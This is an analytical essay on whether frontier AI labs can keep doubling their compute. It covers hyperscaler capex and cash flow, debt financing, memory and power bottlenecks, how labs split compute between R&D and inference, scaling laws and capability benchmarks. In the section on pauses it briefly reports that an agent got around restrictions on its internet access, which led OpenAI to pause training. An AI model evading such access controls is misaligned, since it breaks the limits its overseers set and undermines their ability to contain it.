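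The forecast was much less accurate for xAI, now SpaceXAI, where it treated an announced budget as chips in operation. xAI had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers for 2025, and AI 2027 estimated that this would add 1.3 million H100e. SpaceXAI added about 0.4 million that year, less than a third as much. Some chips may have been bought but not yet running, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

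### Plans and deliveries

When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had reached 10 GW, it was also counting contracted capacity, not just running chips. Its original goal was to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of the total in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. Only 1.9 GW had been running four months earlier, so most of the 10 GW was still to come. OpenAI signed the contracts years ahead of schedule because suppliers were willing to promise the capacity, but they had not yet shown that they could deliver it.

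OpenAI has also pulled back from several sites. An expansion of its data centre in Texas fell through, it paused a project in the UK because of high energy costs, and it dropped a site in Norway. These changes may not reduce its total capacity, since it signed contracts elsewhere during the same months, but they do mean that adding up all its announcements overstates what it will build.

Tangermann cites reporting by Bloomberg and the technology writer Ed Zitron that companies had delayed or cancelled roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States. That figure includes many sites that frontier labs would never have used, and a delay of a few months matters much less than a cancellation. Still, if OpenAI reached 6 GW in 2026 and received only half of the next 6 GW on time, it would end 2027 with about 9 GW instead of 12, so its capacity would grow by half rather than double.

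Some projects have largely kept to their plans. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, and by July the site had 1.1 million. Anthropic has gone well beyond its earlier spending plans. Around the end of 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh, but it has now committed $451.6 billion through 2030. It also says it has underestimated its compute needs.

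The International Energy Agency (IEA) has used satellites to track construction at 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and will reach 50 GW when they are complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is growth of at least 2.9-fold a year, so a large part of what companies announced has been built. But these sites are unusually large and fast-growing, and AI data centres as a whole have grown more slowly.

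The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, including 90 GW for AI. OpenAI's plan would take 28 GW, Anthropic has contracts for 14.8 GW, and Musk wants to build 10 GW in 2027. These total about 53 GW, more than half of the AI capacity the IEA expects, although some of SpaceX's capacity may also be in Anthropic's figure. The total excludes Google and Meta.

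SemiAnalysis expects much more construction than the IEA does. According to Satariano and colleagues, it projects that data centres' electricity use will quadruple by the end of 2030, from an average of 64 GW in 2025, an increase of about 190 GW. The frontier labs' plans would fit easily within that increase. Under the IEA's forecast, the labs could all carry out their plans only if they took a much larger share of the world's new compute than they have so far.

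## What could slow the growth

For the labs to carry out their plans, someone has to pay for the chips, and other companies have to make, house and power them. Money and technology together determine how much computing capacity the world adds in a year:

additions = spending on chips × performance per dollar

The growth factor of additions is the growth factor of spending times that of performance per dollar. The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) have raised their capital expenditure (capex) by about 70% a year. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, additions grow by a factor of 1.7 × 1.30, or about 2.2. Epoch AI more recently estimated that chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), which gives a factor of about 2.5. The 49% is adjusted for inflation. Companies report spending in unadjusted dollars, and in those terms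 the improvement is 45% a year, which still gives about 2.5.

That matches the growth Epoch AI measures in chip sales, but the match is only a partial check, because Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar from the same sales data. The capex figure is independent, but it covers buildings as well as chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026 and the rest into data centres. If the share for buildings rises, chip purchases will grow more slowly than capex.

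Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives the contribution of each factor by year.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 | 1.23 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 | 1.91 | 3.1 |

In 2024 most of the growth came from higher spending, but in 2025 better chips contributed more because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year during the switch to Blackwell. With spending up 70% a year, the computing power added each year would grow 1.8-fold at the slower rate of chip improvement and 3.4-fold at the faster rate. One slow year between chip generations is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended.

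The same formula gives the spending needed for any growth rate. The last column starts from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027, a round figure that Epoch AI's Josh You has used.

| Yearly growth in additions | Spending growth needed if chips improve 49% a year | Spending growth needed if chips improve 30% a year | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.54 | $2.4–3.6 trillion |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | $8–12 trillion |
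| 4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | $19–29 trillion |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output. If the amount of computing power labs add doubled every year, the cost would reach a few percent of today's world output by 2030, or between a sixth and a quarter if the amount quadrupled every year.

Spending forecasts for 2027 are close to what doubling requires. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, a rise of 35 to 39%. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report earnings, three with negative free cash flow") (王, 2026) cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, a rise of nearly 80%. Depending on which forecast is right and how fast chips improve, additions of computing power would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7.

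Recent forecasts have been too low. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

If spending stopped rising, the amount of compute added each year would still grow because chips improve. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 60 of them added in the past year. Spending the same amount again would add 78 to 89 units, increasing capacity by 78 to 89%. If spending stayed at that level for a second year, capacity would grow by another 57 to 70%.

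### When the labs run out of other people's compute

Frontier labs' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because the labs have taken a larger share of it. In May 2026, Josh You argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that they can keep doing this for only a few more years, after which their computing power can grow no faster than chip production. For the labs to keep quadrupling it after that, production would have to speed up, which he doubts can happen without dramatic changes in the economy.

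You's argument starts from the gap between how fast the labs' computing power is growing and how fast the world's is. The evidence for this gap is good for 2025, but You says the record is too short to establish a stable trend. In 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold, which suggests that the gap has persisted, though higher prices account for some of that growth.

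How long the labs can go on gaining depends on their starting share and on how much faster they grow:

share after t years = starting share × (labs' growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)ᵗ

In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. Their compute grows 4-fold a year while the world's grows 3-fold, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

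The world's compute has since grown more slowly than You assumed, by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. If the two labs' compute still grew 4-fold a year, their share would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three. But OpenAI's plan implies growth of only about 3.4-fold a year through 2027, and at that rate You's timetable would barely change.

The five frontier labs as a group have less room to grow. They used about 37% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and if that share rose by a third each year, it would reach 80% in the second half of 2028. Growth would probably become harder well before then. You points out that cloud companies have committed much of the remaining compute to other customers under long contracts. Anthropic got around this by renting Colossus 1, but that did not increase the five labs' combined compute.

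Once the labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute grows at the same rate as the world's. If the world's capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, labs with a constant share would still more than double theirs each year. You's argument is therefore a reason to expect growth to slow from 4-fold to perhaps 2.5-fold a year. The yearly doubling would end only if growth in world spending fell below roughly 34 to 54% a year.

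The last step in the argument is that production can't speed up enough to make up for the lost gains in share. By You's calculation, 4-fold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, when it already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

AI companies' revenue could pay for some of the growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If it then tripled every year, it would reach about $2.8 trillion in August 2029. If the amount of computing power added worldwide doubled every year, it would require $1.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion of spending in 2029, less than the two labs' revenue. If it quadrupled every year, it would require $7 trillion to $9 trillion, and investors would have to cover most of that.

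Even this comparison overstates how much of the cost revenue could cover, because revenue also has to pay for staff, electricity and other expenses. If revenue only doubled each year, it would be about $840 billion in August 2029, less than half of what additions would cost if they kept doubling. You and Bye see signs that revenue growth slowed during 2026. The two labs nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter and then took about four months to double it again, but the dates and amounts are too uncertain for this difference to be strong evidence of a slowdown.

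### Whether the money will hold out

Cloud companies buy many of the chips that labs use, and until recently could pay for them from their own earnings. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before it invests. From 2023 to early 2026, capital spending grew 70% a year, while cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

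The five companies' capital spending overtook their cash flow when projected. From January to September 2026 they spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they had $143.5 billion left over. Their cash flow grew by 29%, faster than the trend, but their capital spending doubled.

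The next table shows each company's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) and the date it would have reached zero under Epoch AI's trends.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Date it would reach zero on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | –$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | –$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | –$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

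Alphabet and Meta ran short of cash earlier than the trends implied. Alphabet burned $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first time it had burned cash in a quarter in its 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). However, a single quarter can be misleading. In the third quarter, Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and spent money stocking up on chips to sell. Without the fine, it would have burned about $3.9 billion that quarter.

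The five companies made up part of the difference by buying back fewer of their own shares. They spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier, so they can't save much more that way. They also sold $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) ("Big tech, record profits but Wall Street trembles"). The article also gives a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they generate, so they would need outside money for about a seventh of the total.

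Investors treat the companies differently, as Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) ("The figure that explains what is frightening Wall Street so much") shows. Microsoft offered $25 billion of bonds in October and received orders for about $115 billion. Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and the credit agency S&P changed the outlook on Meta's debt to negative and expects its free cash flow to be –$71 billion in 2027. Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to Meta, agreed to put a combined $4 billion into the share sale.

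S&P also forecasts that free cash flow at six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, will be negative in 2026 and 2027 and recover by 2029, according to 王. For free cash flow to recover, operating cash flow has to grow faster than capex. If operating cash flow keeps growing at its recent 29% a year, capex has to grow more slowly than that, which is too slow for additions of computing power to keep doubling. The hyperscalers could restore their free cash flow and keep doubling additions only if AI raised their operating cash flow much faster or outside investors paid for a larger share of the chips.

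Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) ("Three big cloud companies call for more capital spending"). SpaceX, by contrast, plans to increase its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value because of AI").

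### How Anthropic borrowed on future revenue

Labs can also get chips that neither they nor the hyperscalers pay for up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Campbell Hutcheson, 2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue was under $9 billion.

About $34.5 billion of it is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

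Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. The gap is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unsupported lenders also charge more for being repaid last.

Five data-centre projects with a combined planned capacity of 1.43 GW raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

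Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports this well for 2026 and 2027, because investors made many of these loans before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, but it is weaker evidence for later years. Broadcom and two investment firms want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so 20 GW would cost about $760 billion, or 15 times the debt in Hutcheson's study. Broadcom and Google would have to back far larger sums, and Google is now short of cash.

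Labs also limit how much compute they buy, because they have to order it before they know how much customers will want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. He would rather lose some customers than risk bankruptcy.

### The sceptics and the revenue

Many sceptics think spending will fall because AI doesn't earn enough to justify it. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* calculates that AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capex. It also cites the investor David Cahn, who estimated that the industry needs $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its infrastructure, when it was earning perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion. The investment bank Jefferies warned of overinvestment in May 2026, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).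 Jefferies expected capex to take 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023. In the first nine months of the year, five of them spent 103% of their operating cash flow on capex.

Revenue has since grown substantially. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. That is about a third of Cahn's $600 billion, but one more year of threefold growth would close the gap, unless Cahn's target rises with the extra infrastructure. Comparing a year's revenue with the same year's capex also makes the shortfall look too large, because companies use the equipment for several years. Google, for example, expects its servers to last six years.

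Cloud sales grew quickly too. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure revenue 48% and Google's cloud revenue 103%. Microsoft's customers have also signed contracts for $677 billion of future business. But some of these sales are to the AI labs themselves. OpenAI alone has promised to pay Microsoft $250 billion, which it can do only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

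Demand for the labs' services exceeded their computing power in 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic restricted use during busy hours. Underpricing may explain the high demand for subscriptions, but it less easily explains the roughly 30% rise in the price of renting chips, because the companies renting them pay full price.

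Investors were less confident by the end of October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the sell-off to fears about five companies' plans to spend up to $828 billion. If share prices stay down, raising money by selling shares will be more expensive, just as several hyperscalers have begun to need to do so.

### Chips, packaging and memory

Buyers with enough money may still be unable to get the chips. An AI chip needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the die data, and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

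Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Growth in AI chip production therefore depended on new packaging and memory capacity, whereas AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and PCs.

Chip packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 at the end of 2024 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity in 2025 was about twice the 2024 level, and the shortage eased.

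Memory then became the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the three suppliers have sold almost everything they can make, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. American chip designers got some extra memory in 2025 because US export controls largely closed the Chinese market to the suppliers, but they can't get that increase again. By the second half of that year, the four designers were already using nearly all the available memory, so they can now grow only as fast as memory production.

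Scarce memory also makes chips more expensive, so a dollar buys less compute. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, partly because newer chips carry more of it. To get more memory, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

TSMC makes a chip's logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Adding production lines takes much longer, so a shortage that began in 2025 could last through 2027.

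Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer manufacturing process that is also in strong demand from other industries. If AI chips needed twice as many wafers each year and total production stayed the same, their share would grow from 12% to nearly all of it in about three years. Better chips would delay that, because each wafer would provide more computing power.

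A tight supply chain can still deliver large increases. The total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, during the memory shortage. Broadcom may have got memory that other buyers would have used, so the doubling is better evidence of growth in Google's computing power than in the world's.

### Power and construction

The chips need a building and a large supply of electricity. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so to open a site by early 2029, companies will usually have to start building it by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that some of the largest sites went from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

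Power capacity need not grow as fast as computing capacity. If computation per watt rises 34% a year, OpenAI's recent average, doubling computing capacity in a year takes 49% more power. If the gain is only 19% a year, as AI 2027's figures imply, doubling takes 68% more.

Waiting for a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), put the time to build new transmission lines in advanced economies at four to eight years. Developers who already have a large grid connection therefore own something scarce. Hutcheson thinks this is why Anthropic is building at five sites of 168 to 430 MW each, most with different developers, since it could then use the connections, permits and equipment those companies had already secured.

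Construction delays are already holding back spending. Microsoft planned to invest about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. It lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion for the same reason. Microsoft had spare cash and investors eager to lend it more, so a lack of money did not hold it back. Reuters, in The Business Times, also reports that shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power have persisted across the industry.

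In late 2026, Microsoft was limited more by supply than by money. Meta may reach its financial limit first, since it is short of cash and has no cloud business that earns money directly from its chips. If memory supply and construction catch up with demand after 2027, money will matter more for everyone, because annual costs will be larger and the hyperscalers will already have used up most of their spare cash flow.

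### Opposition, reviews and pauses

Governments, local residents and the labs themselves can also choose to slow the growth. A data centre usually needs local permits, and people who object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills can delay or block it. For a lab with many sites, opposition at one site mostly causes delay, because the lab can sign contracts elsewhere, as OpenAI did in 2026. Opposition would limit total capacity more if it spread to many places at once, because a replacement site also needs a grid connection.

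Texas, where both OpenAI and Meta have large sites, is reviewing how data centres across the state connect to its grid. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay for a study of their connection and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. These requirements could slow some projects but speed up others by removing duplicate requests from the queue. If a review delayed a fifth of a year's additions until the following year, a lab that had planned to go from 100 units of compute to 200 would end the year with 180.

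OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

A pause in training affects how much computing a lab does, but not necessarily how much capacity it has or is building. Even if a lab left all its chips idle for two weeks, it would lose only about 4% of a year's calculations. It would more likely use the chips to serve customers, especially if it had been turning some away. Supply contracts can also give it a strong reason to do so. Anthropic, for example, owes several of its suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

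Construction continued during the pauses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, and in October they told investors to expect higher spending in 2027. This is limited evidence, because they had ordered most of the equipment long before. A pause of a year or more could have a larger effect, because much of the labs' revenue growth comes from new models, and lenders are financing data centres on the assumption that the labs can pay rent for five to ten years.

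## What another doubling of compute buys in capability

Even if money, chips and power remain sufficient, a lab that doubles its computing capacity won't necessarily double the compute it uses to train its next model, because it also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments.

### Where the compute goes

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of it went to research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion to inference. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research to reach the $5 billion total.

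In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. Half of that year's $16.3 billion in compute spending is about $8 billion, close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI gives as OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute. So while OpenAI's total compute spending rose 2.4-fold, its spending on R&D compute rose only 1.6- to 1.8-fold, and its spending on inference more than quadrupled.

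Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its IPO filing doesn't give the split, but Tom's Hardware worked out limits on it from the accounts. Epoch AI has comparable figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
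| OpenAI, 2025 | $8–9 billion | $7–8 billion | 50–55% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's R&D figure includes its staff's use of Claude, so not all of it went into making new models. Still, Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it was giving up sales to do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things the public should be able to track, one of which is how labs allocate compute.

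Most R&D compute doesn't go into training released models either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest paid for experiments, model-generated training text, and models that were never released. OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million, or 7% of its total compute spending that year.

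These shares are rough estimates. The largest run in OpenAI's total is GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Those ranges put the run's cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, and even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D spending. The shares also measure money, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because chips often sit idle between experiments or after a job fails.

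OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, yet the final training run for GPT-5, its flagship that year, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5's development, including experiments, probably took more compute overall than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

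### Customers want the same chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. If both figures are right, labs will have to use a growing share of new capacity to serve customers, raise prices or turn some customers away.

The supply-side estimate is better. Epoch AI modelled how fast the world's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusted the results to match 111 real tests. Long prompts, which coding agents often use, greatly reduce output because the chips have more text to process before they answer and more to read from memory for each token they write. At the end of 2025, the chips could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second from prompts of 128,000.

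The figure for demand comes from two counts of tokens. Google counted those processed by its own services, and the research group Exponential View counted those from all providers. Both counts grew about 10-fold in a year. But a token from a small model that summarises search results takes far less compute than one from a frontier model, and neither count separates the two. Demand for compute has probably grown more slowly than demand for tokens.

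Even if customer demand outgrew capacity by less than this, a doubling could leave researchers with no more compute. Suppose a lab splits 100 units of capacity evenly between R&D and inference, then doubles its capacity to 200. If its customers now need three times as much inference, that takes 150 units and leaves researchers with the 50 they had before.

Labs short of inference compute can also give each customer less without changing the model. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. Boris Cherny, who leads its coding product Claude Code, also said that a default setting for how the model thinks had been lowered.

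### How training compute outgrew the chip supply

Training runs have nevertheless grown faster than the world's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The computing power the world adds has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and OpenAI's capacity about 4-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than both because each run used only a small share of the world's chips and early runs were short.

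Developers used more chips at once, used better chips and let them run for longer. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI finds that runs also became about 1.4 times longer each year. That leaves a factor of 2.5, which is the growth in how much developers spent per month of training:

5 ≈ 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.4 (more computation per dollar) × 2.5 (more money per month)

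Runs can't keep getting longer, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, a month of training is worth about 4 times as much if the run starts a year later. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with the chips and methods of that time, so its value is proportional to

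L × 4⁻ᴸ

This is highest when L is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.7 years. Unrounded inputs give 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Once training runs stop getting longer, the other two factors alone would increase training compute about 3.6-fold a year. The increase could be nearer 3-fold, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, which is more than they would contribute if they accounted for a factor of 1.4 in fivefold annual growth. Developers could make up for the slower growth by using more chips, including chips at several sites.

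There is also a limit to the share of its chips that a lab can give to one run. When OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, it had around 200,000 H100e, assuming steady growth between its year-end figures. The run would have used between a fifth and a half of them. OpenAI could have made the run two to five times larger by using all of them, but it would have had to halt everything else. Once a run uses all of a lab's chips, it can grow no faster than the lab's capacity.

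Nobody outside the labs can be sure that 5-fold growth has continued, and GPT-5 is a reason to doubt it. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the training compute of frontier models released after early 2025 whose developers don't publish them. Anthropic's R&D compute spending grew about 5-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, so it could have afforded much larger training runs, but the accounts don't show whether it did any.

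### What scaling laws predict

Researchers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will change a language model's prediction error, or loss. The model learns by guessing the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better guesses.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with this formula:

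loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E, about 1.69, is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no one can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the reducible error. A and B are constants, and the exponents α (0.34) and β (0.28) determine how quickly the error falls as the model and the text grow.

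Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, both terms stay in a fixed proportion to each other. To multiply both by a factor x, N has to change by x to the power −1/α, and D by x to the power −1/β. Compute therefore changes by x to the power −(1/α + 1/β), which is about −6.5. Turning this around,

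reducible error ∝ compute^(−1/6.5) ≈ compute^(−0.15)

Doubling the compute cuts the reducible error by about 10%. Ten times the compute cuts it by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The exact figures are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got exponents that imply a fall of 12% per doubling and 34% per tenfold increase.

The improvement is even smaller as a share of the total error. DeepMind used its findings to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Doubling its training compute would cut the total loss to about 1.91. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 14.8%.

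But small changes in prediction error can greatly change what a model can do. The loss averages this error over all kinds of text, and most tokens, such as those in the second half of a common phrase, are easy for any decent model to predict. The improvement may be concentrated in a few difficult tokens, such as the one that determines whether a proof is correct.

Small improvements also add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks. With 10% fewer mistakes it completes 40%, and with half as many, 61%. The formula doesn't cover how errors on real tasks relate to errors in predicting text, so we can't use it to tell which of these improvements a doubling of compute would bring.

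The formula also assumes that the developer has enough new text. Ten times the compute calls for about 3.5 times as much text, and a developer that runs out of good text will gain less than the formula predicts.

### Measured capability

To measure capability itself, researchers have to rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many of them. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year.

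Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 around 8 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, so the recent rate is close to 16 points a year.

The index rises in a straight line while compute grows exponentially, but this doesn't mean that the extra compute is buying less and less. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses them so that the scores fit this curve as closely as possible:

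score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones is then e^(s(C − D)), so each additional point on the index multiplies that ratio by the same factor. If 14 points made the ratio ten times as high, a model that got half of a benchmark right would have a successor a year later that got 91% right, and the next would get 99%. Steady growth in the index is exponential growth in this ratio, just as steady growth in a logarithm is exponential growth in the number behind it.

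A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists one analysis that found Claude models better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall scores suggest, though it lists another that found benchmark scores well correlated even across different fields.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that this time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for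 the length of task that models have an 80% chance of completing, and Anthropic gave a figure of "roughly every four months".

At that rate, the time horizon grows 8-fold a year, but METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure it. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate beyond its longest tasks to estimate the length at which the model would fail half the time. The trend is therefore good evidence about models up to early 2026 but weak evidence about later ones.

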